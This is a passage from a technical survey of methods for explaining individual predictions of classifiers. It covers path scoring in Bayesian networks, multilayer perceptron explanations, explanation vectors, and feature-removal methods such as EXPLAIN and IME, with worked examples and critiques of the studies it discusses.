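Multiplying the target's prior odds by the effects of all the arguments gives an estimate of the network's conclusion. Sevilla and colleagues compared this estimate with that of a standard approximate inference algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries. The average error in the probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.14, though the rank correlation was at least 0.92 on every network. Their conclusion that the method "accurately approximates" the algorithm is too strong, because an error of ten percentage points could easily change a medical decision. The high correlation better supports a weaker claim, that the arguments usually point in the right direction.

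The method is also slow. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Even after limiting each argument to two paths, Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of around 20 variables.

They then asked 25 people working in computer science and engineering to compare three explanations of inferences in the Asia network. One gave only the probabilities before and after the findings, one used factor arguments, and one used the method of Kyrimi and colleagues. Only two participants were experienced users of Bayesian networks. The results exclude four people who misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

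| Measure | Before and after | Factor arguments | Kyrimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped understanding (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 4.1 | 3.15 |
| Votes for best understanding | 9 | 27 | 5 |

The participants clearly preferred factor arguments, but the study didn't test whether they could predict what the network would do with different findings. The test on the votes also treats the 41 votes as independent, though they came from 21 people. Some participants complained of too much detail. The most popular combination, with 19 of 36 votes, was factor arguments alongside the simple before-and-after display.

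### Scoring a path cheaply

BANTER, the tutoring program, avoided most of this computation by using a path's weakest point, the variable whose probability changed least, as the path's score. *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) compares a related weakest-link rule with multiplying the strengths of the links. Multiplying makes sense because, in a chain of yes-or-no variables, the correlation between the two ends is exactly the product of the correlations along the links. In the disease example, with a prior of 10%, the correlation is 0.473 between H and M and 0.878 between M and F. Their product, 0.415, is the correlation between H and F. The weakest link alone would give 0.473, as though the test detected inflammation perfectly.

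The product had clearly lower error than the weakest-link rule on four standard networks, including Asia, and showed no clear difference on a fifth. On a sixth, Hailfinder, the weakest-link rule had lower error (0.017 against 0.030), though without a significance test. Keeping only the half of the relevant findings with the highest path scores left the target's most likely value unchanged in 95% to 99% of queries. This is a lenient standard, because a value's probability can fall from 95% to 55% and still be the highest. On six of seven networks, scoring the paths took longer than the inference time it saved, so the method is useful for showing the path that accompanies each finding rather than for speed.

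## Explaining a multilayer perceptron through its hidden units and its inputs

A doctor can follow a path through a Bayesian network because its intermediate variables have names, such as inflammation. The hidden units of a multilayer perceptron are unnamed and get their weights from training, so an analyst has to work out from those weights what each unit responds to. The perceptron also requires a number for every input, so the analyst can't simply leave a finding out.

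Some researchers traced a prediction back through the hidden units, while others changed the inputs and recorded how the output changed. Both approaches have problems with units that are already at their maximum activation.

### A saturated unit

Take a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs:

f = sigmoid(4x1 + 4x2 − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If both inputs are 1, the weighted sum is 6 and the output is 0.9975. The unit is saturated, meaning it is on the flat upper part of its S-shaped curve. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure x1's contribution to the output.

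| Question at the input (1, 1) | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if x1 changes slightly? | 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| How far does it fall if x1 is 0 and x2 stays at 1? | 0.9975 − 0.8808 | 0.117 |
| How far does it fall if both are 0? | 0.9975 − 0.1192 | 0.878 |

The derivative of 0.01 shows that a small change in x1 would barely change the output, which is useful to someone who wants to adjust the case slightly. The drop of 0.117 measures how much the output depended on x1 given that x2 was also on. The drop of 0.878 measures the effect of the two inputs together. The drops from removing them one at a time add up to only about a quarter of that (0.117 + 0.117 = 0.234), because either input can keep the unit on without the other, much like the duplicate laboratory tests in INSITE.

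If this unit is the network's output, the analyst can avoid the problem by measuring log odds. The log odds are 4x1 + 4x2 − 2, so each input contributes 4 whether or not the other is on. This doesn't work for a saturated hidden unit, because the next layer receives 0.9975 instead of 6, and changing the scale at the network's output can't undo the flattening.

### Tracing a prediction through the hidden units

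In 1996 Vaughn, at Cranfield University, published a method for explaining a multilayer perceptron's output one case at a time. The method first finds the hidden units, which Vaughn calls feature detectors, that drive the output for that case. It then finds and ranks the inputs that activate those units.

In a small example network, all three yes-or-no inputs are on. Hidden unit A is the saturated unit above, and hidden unit B is sigmoid(3x3 − 1.5). The output score is 5A + 2B − 3, and a positive score means "yes". A is 0.998 and adds 4.99 to the score, while B is 0.818 and adds 1.64. A therefore contributes the most to the score, and inputs x1 and x2 activate it.

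Ranking the inputs is harder, because the order depends on the measure.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the weights from input to output | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Fall in the score when the input alone is set to 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.27 |
| Derivative of the score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

x1 and x2 rank first by weight, while x3 ranks first by the other two measures. Yet setting both x1 and x2 to 0 lowers the score by 4.39, far more than setting x3 to 0 does. Here, explaining the score through the hidden units reveals that x1 and x2 work as a pair, which testing the inputs one at a time does not.

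Products of weights are also the basis of two older measures of a whole network. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, explain that Garson's method sums the absolute values of these products over the hidden units, while Olden's keeps their signs. Neither method uses the input values of a particular case, whereas Vaughn's explanations depend on the case. Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (2001), in *A full explanation facility for a MLP network that classifies low-back-pain patients*, call each explanation a "non-linear ranked data relationship" of key inputs. That description fits a ranking by effect on the output better than a ranking by weights, which would ignore each unit's nonlinearity.

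The ranked inputs of a training case can also be turned into a rule. *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a MLP network* (Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues, 1998) presents this as a way to avoid searching through combinations of inputs. However, a rule based on one case may be stricter than the network requires. In the example, "if x1 and x2, then yes" is true of the network, but so is "if x1, then yes". Finding the shorter rule requires testing what happens without x2.

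In an early application, *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a multilayer perceptron network*, Vaughn, Ong and Cavill (1997) explained a network that sorted life assurance applicants into standard and non-standard risks. They compared the rules from the ranked inputs with the training data and concluded that the network had learned sensibly. An insurer could use this comparison to check the model as well as individual decisions, and spot a rule that makes no sense before using the network.

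### Finding the doctors' mistakes

The main application was a network for diagnosing low back pain, built with surgeons at Princess Margaret Hospital in Swindon. *A Data Visualization Method for Investigating the Reliability* (Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues, 2002) describes data from more than two hundred patients, including symptoms, physical examinations and clinical assessments, converted into yes-or-no inputs. The surgeons gave each patient a presumptive diagnosis of simple low back pain, nerve root pain or abnormal illness behaviour (roughly, complaints that physical disease does not adequately explain). The network had 48 inputs, 5 hidden units and 3 outputs. It agreed with the surgeons on 99% of 97 training cases and 77% of 99 test cases.

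Averaging the ranked inputs over the training cases that share a diagnosis gives a profile of that diagnosis, which clinicians can check. In *The Use of a Knowledge Discovery Method*, Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (2000) checked the profiles and found four training cases with the wrong diagnosis and two that were irrelevant to the task. They then compared the profiles with the test cases that the network had got wrong, and found that the clinicians had misdiagnosed some of those too. The profiles also helped them build a network with about half as many inputs, which did only marginally worse on the test cases.

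These discoveries are the best evidence that the explanations were useful, since they led people to errors in the data that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. But the check on the test cases covered only those in which the network disagreed with the clinicians, so it could not find a misdiagnosis that the network had reproduced. Correcting only the disagreements would also raise the network's measured accuracy, even if the clinicians had made just as many mistakes in the cases where the network agreed with them.

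Vaughn and colleagues also used the hidden units to warn surgeons about unfamiliar cases. They treated each unit as on if its output was at least 0.5 and off otherwise. The five units have 32 possible on-off patterns, each corresponding to one region of the input space. The correctly classified training cases fell into only 11 of these regions. Of the 46 training cases that the network classified as nerve root pain, 37 shared the pattern 00110. If a new patient's pattern fell outside the familiar regions, the program warned that the diagnosis might be unreliable.

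This warning would have caught only one of the network's 23 errors. Three test cases fell into regions with no training cases, and the network was right about two of them. The number of training cases in a region was a better guide to whether the network was right. In the most populated region for each diagnosis, the network was right about 51 of 62 test cases (82%), compared with 25 of 37 (68%) everywhere else.

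Rounding the hidden units to on or off also loses information. Vaughn and colleagues point out that a case with a unit output of 0.4 is much closer to the boundary than one with an output of 0.1, although both count as off. Some regions lay between two diagnoses, and the network's output there was mixed. In region 10100, for example, nerve root pain scored only slightly higher than abnormal illness behaviour.

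Times Higher Education's *Backing up backs* (2000) reported that the network could "accurately diagnose" lower back pain, which overstates 77% agreement. Michael Foy, one of the surgeons, hoped that such networks would help with early diagnosis, so that general practitioners could resume managing back problems. He also hoped to learn why some patients did badly after technically adequate operations. The second aim is much harder for an explanation to meet, because changing a feature that the network uses may not change how a patient recovers.

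### Varying one input over its range

An analyst can leave the hidden units aside and test an input by changing it by more than a tiny amount. Baehrens and colleagues describe a method of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which Féraud and Clérot published in 2002 and based on a measure called causal importance. It moves one feature from a to b, the ends of a chosen interval, while all the others keep their values:

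change due to feature i = f(x with xi = b) − f(x with xi = a).

"Causal" refers here only to the effect of an input on the network's output.

To cover the feature's whole range, the analyst can average the size of the change over the feature's distribution. If P(u) is the share of cases in which the feature has the value u, the average is

Σ P(u) · |f(x) − f(x with xi = u)|.

Without the absolute value, this average is the contribution by marginal removal, which has a sign. If half of the replacement values raise the output by 0.3 and half lower it by 0.3, the signed average is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.3. The signed average shows whether the present value pushed the output up or down compared with a typical value, while the average size shows whether the feature matters at all in this case.

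Both depend on how common the feature's value is. For the saturated unit at (1, 1), suppose x1 is on in half of all cases. Half of the replacements then change nothing and half lower the output by 0.117, so the average decrease is 0.058. If x1 is on in 90% of cases, the average decrease is only 0.012. The model and the case are the same in both calculations, but in the second, x1 being on is much less unusual and so needs less explaining.

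Féraud and Clérot measured importance for clusters of cases, formed from the activations of the hidden units. The saturated unit shows why hidden activations can make better clusters than the inputs do. The input (0, 1) is equally close to (1, 1) and (0, 0), since it differs from each in one feature. But the unit's output is 0.88 at (0, 1), 0.998 at (1, 1) and 0.12 at (0, 0). Clustering by the unit's output groups (0, 1) with (1, 1), because the network responds to them in almost the same way.

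An average over a cluster can still misrepresent its members. The input (1, 0) also gives an output of 0.88 and belongs in the same cluster as (0, 1) and (1, 1). Moving x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.117 in the two cases where x2 is 1, and by 0.762 in the case where x2 is 0. The average change, 0.332, is wrong for all three cases. In 2007, Lemaire and Féraud applied a similar approach to one case at a time, which avoids this averaging.

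Baehrens and colleagues object that varying each input in turn gives no way to measure interactions between features. In the saturated unit, for example, no change to x1 alone at (1, 1) reveals the 0.878 that the two inputs account for together. Varying one feature with the others fixed can also produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of employment. Pizarroso and colleagues make this criticism of Lek's profile method, a related technique that varies one input while holding the others at fixed levels. The network's output for such a combination may be arbitrary, because it had no similar cases to fit during training.

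### Explanation vectors

Derivatives avoid unlikely combinations by staying close to the actual case. They were an early choice for explaining neural networks. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, suggested that an input might be a key factor if a small change in it causes a drastic change in the output. But an input can also matter a great deal when its derivative is close to zero, as with the saturated unit.

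In a multilayer perceptron, the chain rule gives the derivatives exactly. If a network with one hidden layer has the score Σ vj·hj + c, where hj is the sigmoid output of hidden unit j, wji is the weight from input i to that unit and vj is the unit's weight in the score, then

derivative with respect to xi = Σ vj · hj(1 − hj) · wji.

The factor hj(1 − hj) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when hj = 1/2 and is nearly zero when the unit is saturated. Derivatives therefore give most weight to hidden units with activations near 1/2, even if other units contribute most of the score. This is why x3 ranked so far above x1 and x2 in the small network.

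Two networks can make nearly the same predictions and still have different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a model changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but its derivative by as much as 1. Pizarroso and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they recommend derivatives partly because any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same ones, however it was trained. They are right that inputs need a common scale before their derivatives are compared, since measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes its derivative a hundred times smaller.

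Baehrens and colleagues call the vector of derivatives of the predicted probability an explanation vector. Their largest test used 6,512 chemical compounds with laboratory results on whether each causes DNA mutations. Each compound's features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts from a compound's similarity to the training examples, on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for the other 4,512. The classifier ranked a mutagenic compound above a non-mutagenic one about 84% of the time.

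Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make a compound mutagenic, and that five others counteract them. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by their average derivative, nine of the ten toxicophores were near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contained it. The five protective substructures were near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. A chemist without this knowledge could have learned much of it from the explanations.

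The explanations of single compounds revealed an exception that the averages hid. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually make a compound mutagenic, had positive derivatives in almost all the compounds that contained them, except in steroids, where the derivatives were just below zero. Earlier laboratory work had established that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, and the classifier learned this exception without explicit information about steroids. As a control, Baehrens and colleagues compared randomly chosen compounds with the rest and found no significant difference (p = 0.12).

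The agreement with chemistry is evidence about the classifier more than about the explanation method. Derivatives follow the model exactly by definition, so they would have been just as faithful to a classifier that had learned incorrect chemistry. They also describe the effect of very small changes, whereas a chemist has to add or remove a whole substructure. Where the probability is sharply curved, the derivative and the effect of the whole change can differ as much as 0.01 and 0.117 did for the saturated unit.

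An explanation vector covers changes in any combination of features, which Baehrens and colleagues count as an advantage over methods that change one feature at a time or omit a set. But for a very small change, the effect of a combination is the sum of the separate effects. At (1, 1), raising or lowering both inputs of the saturated unit together changes the output at a rate of 0.02, twice the rate for either one. The vector does not show that turning both off would lower the output by 0.878.

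Some classifiers output only a label, which has no derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build an imitation that estimates the probability of a class from the labels the classifier gives to nearby points, with closer points counting more. They choose how far "nearby" extends so that the imitation's labels match the classifier's as often as possible. They tried this on a classifier that separated handwritten 2s from 8s in 256-pixel images, and the imitation's labels differed from the classifier's on only 2% of the test images. Changing an image step by step in the direction of its explanation vector turned some 2s into recognisable 8s by adding the missing strokes. Some 8s never became 2s, probably because they were surrounded by other 8s in the data.

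Because this method's explanations depend only on the labels a classifier assigns, they may not match its reasons for those labels. Two classifiers that give every point the same label get the same explanation, even if one is nearly certain where the other is undecided.

Zero derivatives remain the hardest problem. Baehrens and colleagues consider three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so every derivative there is zero, although the horizontal position clearly determines the class. Second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes, can show that the horizontal direction is the one that matters. They can't give it a sign, and no sign would be correct, because moving left and moving right both lead out of the class.

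If the probability is flat all around the point, the second derivatives are zero too. Smoothing the imitation can restore a slope at points not too far from a boundary, but the explanation then describes the smoother model. Baehrens and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the boundary or extending methods that omit features. Both approaches look beyond the point's immediate surroundings and would take more computation.

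## Removing one feature at a time from any classifier

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, at the University of Ljubljana, published a method of omitting features in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. It needs nothing from a classifier except its predicted probabilities, so it works with a decision tree, a support vector machine or a neural network alike. It removes one feature, recomputes the prediction and reports the difference:

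contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x without feature i).

INSITE's one-way analysis also removes one finding at a time, but a Bayesian network can run with a finding missing and most classifiers can't run with a feature missing. Much of the method therefore consists of defining "without feature i".

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a practical reason for using one explanation method for every type of model. If a hospital replaces its classifier with a better one of a different type, it must also replace any explanation method built for the old type, and the doctors must learn to read the new explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also note that Lemaire and colleagues published a method with the same basic approach in 2008.

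### Three scales

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko measure the difference on three scales. If p is the probability of a class given all the features, and q is its probability without feature i, then

probability difference = p − q

information difference = log₂ p − log₂ q

weight of evidence = log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(q/(1 − q)).

The choice can change which of two features looks more important. Suppose removing one feature lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.90, and removing a feature in another case lowers a probability from 0.60 to 0.51.

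| Scale | From 0.99 to 0.90 | From 0.60 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Information difference | 0.14 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Weight of evidence | 3.46 bits | 0.53 bits |

The two features score the same on the first scale. The second feature scores higher on the information scale, but the first scores much higher by weight of evidence because it raised the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1. The information scale is also asymmetric. The first feature adds only 0.14 bits to the class but takes 3.32 bits from the alternative, whose probability it cuts from 0.10 to 0.01. Its weight of evidence is 3.46 bits for the class and −3.46 bits for the alternative.

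With more than two classes, a class's probability can fall because that class lost support or because another gained some. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), which adapted the method to image networks, gives the example of a photograph for which a network's three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. The pictures explaining the three raw class scores looked much the same, since all elephants share most features. In the pictures explaining the probabilities, which depend on all the class scores together, the ears stood out as the feature that decided between the three.

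### Standing in for a missing value

A few classifiers accept "unknown" as a value. For the rest, one could retrain the classifier without the feature, but this is slow and yields a different model, which may rely on other features to make up for the loss. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead keep the classifier and try out every value that the feature might have had. Ideally, the method would average these predictions in proportion to each value's probability given the other features, as a Bayesian network does. An ordinary classifier has no record of these probabilities, though, and estimating them for every combination of features would take an enormous amount of data. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore use marginal removal, weighting each value a of the feature Ai by its share of all training cases:

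f(x without i) = Σ P(Ai = a) · f(x with Ai = a).

For naive Bayes, this shortcut can be exact. If the features are independent overall as well as within each class, the classifier is a product,

P(class | x) = P(class) × [P(class | a1)/P(class)] × … × [P(class | an)/P(class)].

Averaging the factor for feature i over the feature's overall distribution gives P(class)/P(class), which is 1. This removes the factor and leaves the others unchanged, just as deleting the feature would.

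Most naive Bayes programs, however, assume independence only within each class and rescale the results so that the class probabilities add up to 1, which makes the shortcut only approximate. The earlier patient's two findings had likelihood ratios of 8 and 1/2. Suppose the first finding occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, and the second in 40% and 80%. With both findings, the probability of disease is 50%. Deleting the first lowers it to 11.1%, so the first finding's weight of evidence is 3 bits, as before. Averaging over the first finding's presence and absence, using its overall frequency of 24%, gives a probability of 14.1% and a weight of 2.61 bits. The results differ because the second finding makes the disease less likely, which lowers the probability of the first finding from 24% to 17.8%.

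The shortcut is much worse when features are closely related. Zintgraf and colleagues call it "a very crude approximation" for images, where a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. They replace a square patch of pixels, 10 by 10 in most of their experiments, with values drawn to fit the surrounding pixels. They slide the patch across the image and average the results for each pixel over all the patches that contain it. Marginal removal had marked some pixels as important even though they were easy to predict from the surrounding pixels, and the new method gave such pixels less weight. The method took between 20 and 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Zintgraf and colleagues removed patches partly because they expected that removing a single pixel would not affect a network's output. To their surprise, it had a measurable effect, but the signs of the resulting contributions were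 hard to interpret.

### Numerical features

A feature such as temperature has too many possible values to try each one. The method divides the feature's range into intervals, uses the midpoint of each as a replacement value, and weights each midpoint by the share of cases in that interval. The result can depend heavily on the choice of intervals.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if a reading lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise, and the readings in the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A patient has a reading of 0.5, so the output is 1. The average output over all possible readings is 0.4, so the reading should contribute 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

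| Number of equal intervals | Average output at the midpoints | Contribution of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With two intervals, both midpoints (0.25 and 0.75) fall outside the normal range, so the method gives the reading all the credit. With one interval, the only replacement value is the patient's own reading. Using many narrow intervals solves the problem here but requires more predictions.

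*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes free software for the method, by then called EXPLAIN. By default, the software chooses intervals with ReliefF, which measures how well a feature separates cases of different classes. This is reasonable if the model has learned the boundaries that are in the data. But a boundary the model has learned by mistake may fall in the middle of an interval, so the explanation may miss an error it ought to reveal.

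### Drawing the contributions

The method displays its results as a bar chart with one row per feature. Bars to the right support the chosen class and bars to the left count against it. Robnik-Šikonja illustrates this with the *Titanic* data and a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest gave one first-class adult man a 32% chance of survival. His sex counted against him and his class in his favour, while being an adult made little difference. (He survived.)

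The thinner bars above each bar show the average positive and average negative contributions of the same value across all passengers. First class helped this man less than it helped first-class passengers on average. In the forest, being male contributed positively for some men and negatively for others. The naive Bayes nomogram could not show this variation, because it gives every man the same −30 points. Averaging positive and negative contributions separately also avoids the cancellation that hid the effect of petal size in the iris data.

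Robnik-Šikonja recommends these charts for winning users' trust. He writes that explanations of a few cases convince users more than a high reported accuracy does, if the explanations match the users' own understanding. This works even for wrong predictions, he adds, if the reasoning is sensible. He is probably right about what convinces people, but an explanation can match a user's beliefs without matching what the model computes, so the user's approval is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

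### A test against known answers

To test the method, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used five artificial problems for which they knew the correct explanation of every case. They trained five kinds of classifier on each problem and measured how far each classifier's explanations were from the correct ones. On every problem, the explanations of the best-suited classifier were the closest. Their distances were 0.06 for naive Bayes, 0.01 for a decision tree, 0.08 for nearest neighbour (which copies the class of the most similar training cases), 0.04 for a support vector machine and 0.16 for a neural network.

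Robnik-Šikonja later summarized the result as better models producing better explanations. The test's design makes this result almost automatic. The correct explanations describe the problem, and a model that has learned the problem well computes nearly the same function, so a method that describes the model will also nearly describe the problem. The test does show that the explanations depend on the model, since otherwise all the classifiers would have had the same distance on a given problem, but it does not show how faithful the explanations are.

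On the first problem, which suited naive Bayes, the neural network was nearly as accurate as naive Bayes (0.89 against 0.90), but its distance from the correct explanation was greater (0.27 against 0.06). The distance alone doesn't show whether the method explained the network badly or correctly reported that the network had reached nearly the same accuracy in a different way.

The second possibility is quite realistic. Suppose that two classes are equally common, that feature A matches the class in 90% of cases and B in 80%, and that the two features are independent within each class. The correct explanation of the problem gives A a weight of 3.17 bits and B a weight of 2 bits, with signs that depend on their values. Since A always outweighs B, a model that ignores B gives the same answer in every case as one that uses both features, and both models are right 90% of the time. A faithful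 explanation of the model that ignores B gives B a weight of zero, which the test would count as an error. Conversely, a program that printed the correct explanation of the problem without using the model would get a distance of zero for every classifier.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes its correct answers from the model's own behaviour rather than from the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) criticises some recent benchmarks for still using the data, because the resulting answers may not fit an imperfectly trained model.

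Another remedy is to run the explanation method on the true function before running it on trained models. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, did this for a method for finding interacting pairs of features. On the true functions, 99.8% of the pairs it ranked highest did interact. On trained models, the figure fell to between 86% and 91%. The errors on the true functions must come from the explanation method, while the additional errors on trained models come from both the method and the models. The 2008 distances also combine both sources of error, but there is no figure for the true function to compare them with.

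### A perfect model with an empty explanation

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did examine one problem in which the model makes no mistakes, and it reveals a fault that must belong to the method. A case has four features, each 0 or 1. The class is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise:

C = A1 AND (A2 = A3).

A4 is irrelevant. All 16 combinations are equally common, and the model has learned the rule exactly.

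At (1, 0, 0, 1), the class is 1. Changing A1 to 0 would change the class to 0, so averaging over the two values of A1 lowers the probability of class 1 from 1 to 0.5. The same is true of A2 and A3, since changing either one breaks the equality. Changing A4 has no effect. The first three features each score 4.09 bits and A4 scores 0, which is a sensible explanation.

A probability of 1 means infinite odds, and so an infinite weight of evidence. The method avoids this with a Laplace correction, which replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases and K is the number of classes. With 16 cases and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18, or odds of 17 to 1, while 0.5 remains 0.5. The contribution is therefore the base-2 logarithm of 17, or 4.09 bits. With 1,000 training cases, the same model and the same prediction would give about 9.97 bits.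 Near certainty, the size of a contribution depends on the amount of data as well as the model, so such figures are not comparable between datasets of different sizes.

At (0, 0, 1, 0), the class is 0 for two separate reasons: A1 is 0, and A2 differs from A3. Changing A1 removes only the first reason, and changing A2 or A3 removes only the second. No single change alters the class, so every feature scores 0.

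The table gives the scores for the predicted class in all the cases. A4, which always scores 0, is left out.

| A1, A2, A3 | Class | Score of A1 | Score of A2 | Score of A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A quarter of all cases get an empty explanation, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko call the method's main weakness. More data or better training would not help, because the model is already perfect and completely certain. A1, which would have settled the class by itself, gets the same score of 0 as A4, which never matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who call the approach "myopic", illustrate the same problem with "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both score zero, like INSITE's duplicate laboratory tests.

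INSITE's safeguard of removing all the rejected findings together would at least have revealed a problem. With every feature unknown, the probability of class 0 is 0.75, so the features at (0, 0, 1, 0) together raised it by 0.25, but the scores account for none of this increase. At (1, 0, 0, 1), the scores add up to too much. On the probability scale, the three scores of 0.5 total 1.5, although the features together raised the probability of class 1 by only 0.75. Scoring features by removing every combination of them corrects both totals.

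The method can work even when features interact. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (2013), by Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, is too harsh in saying that methods of this kind work as long as the features do not interact, and otherwise give misleading explanations. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a parity problem, in which the class is 1 if an odd number of three features are 1. The features interact as strongly as possible, but any single change reverses the class, so each of the three scores 0.5 on the probability scale and an irrelevant fourth scores 0. The method identifies the right features when the prediction needs all of them, even if their scores add up to too much, but it fails when the prediction has more support than it needs.

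A feature can also score zero because another feature prevents it from affecting the output. In the logical AND of x1 and x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is 0 whatever x1 is, so x1 scores zero. Oh separates this from the OR case by adding two comparisons, both of which assume that each feature is 1 in half of all cases. The first measures how much the feature changes the average output when all the others are unknown. Knowing that x1 is 1 raises the average by 0.25 in both cases, from 0.75 to 1 for OR and from 0.25 to 0.5 for AND. The second measures how much the other feature changes the average output when x1 is unknown. This is +0.25 for OR, where x2 alone can make the output 1, and −0.25 for AND, where x2 keeps the output at 0. Oh labels x1 "redundant" in the OR case and "gated" in the AND case. On trained models, the labels were right for 74% of redundant features and 76% of gated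 ones.

These labels help with A1 at (0, 0, 1, 0), which is labeled redundant, but not with A2 or A3. We cannot tell from A2 = 0 alone whether A2 equals A3, so A2 has no effect alone or in context, and Oh's rules would label it inactive. An analyst has to remove or reveal A2 and A3 together to find out what they do.

### Duplicated features

When two features always have the same value, the results of removing one at a time depend on how the model uses them. Suppose a finding carries 3 bits of evidence and the data list it twice. Naive Bayes counts it twice, so with exact deletion each copy scores 3 bits, which is correct because the model added 6 bits in total. If a decision tree splits on only one copy, that copy gets all the credit and the other gets none. If a model adds up evidence and divides the weight between the copies, each gets about half the credit. Both copies score zero only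 if either one is enough for the model's prediction, as in "1 OR 1".

*TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting, added redundant features to its data. Removing each feature alone recovered about half of the pair's joint contribution, because the remaining copy made up for the missing one. Lowering the correlation between the features to 0.20 eliminated the shortfall.

Using overall frequencies instead of conditional ones is crude, but it helps when features are duplicated. One copy determines the other, so conditional removal would replace a copy's value with the same value and give every duplicate a score of zero in all four models. Marginal removal lets the copies differ, so it can detect that a model uses them. But it does this with unrealistic cases in which two identical measurements disagree, and it is disputed whether the model's output on such cases means anything.

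Robnik-Šikonja argues that the weakness rarely matters in practice, because EXPLAIN and the method that removes every combination mostly produce similar explanations. He suggests that real data contain few redundant features, and fewer still of equal strength, and that when one is stronger the learning algorithm picks it and drops the other. This fits decision trees better than naive Bayes, which keeps every feature. The weakness can also occur without redundant features. The features in C = A1 AND (A2 = A3) were independent of one another, yet a quarter of the explanations were empty. The weakness arises when the model has more than one sufficient reason for its answer, as it often does for a well-supported diagnosis.

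The method's great advantage is that it needs few predictions. With twenty features of five values each, it needs about a hundred to explain one case, whereas twenty features have more than a million combinations. Robnik-Šikonja advises running both methods on a sample of cases and using the faster one if they agree. The sample should include plenty of cases in which the model is very confident, since these are the most likely to have more features supporting the prediction than it needs.

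## Removing every combination of features

In *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008) tested the one-at-a-time method extensively and found several shortcomings. They proposed replacing it with the all-subsets method, which is based on interactions between features, and developed the new method further in 2009, 2010 and 2013. Robnik-Šikonja's software includes it under the name IME.

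### The effect of a known subset

The method starts by asking how far a set S of feature values, with all the other values unknown, moves the prediction from its average:

Δ(S) = E[f given the values in S] − E[f].

In the "1 OR 1" example, the average output is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1, so all three effects are 1/4. Removing one input at a time does not show this rise.

The same calculation works for C = A1 AND (A2 = A3), the problem on which removing one feature at a time left a quarter of the explanations empty. The table gives the probability of class 1 when only some of the values are known. All values are independent and equally likely. The table omits A4, which never affects the class.

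| Known features | Prediction at (0, 0, 1) | Effect | Prediction at (1, 0, 0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| A2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| A1, A3 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| A2, A3 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | +3/4 |

### Dividing the interactions

The next step is to turn these eight effects into three contributions. The method first works out the interaction of each subset, which is the part of its effect that its smaller subsets don't explain:

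I(S) = Δ(S) − the sum of I(W) over all smaller subsets W of S.

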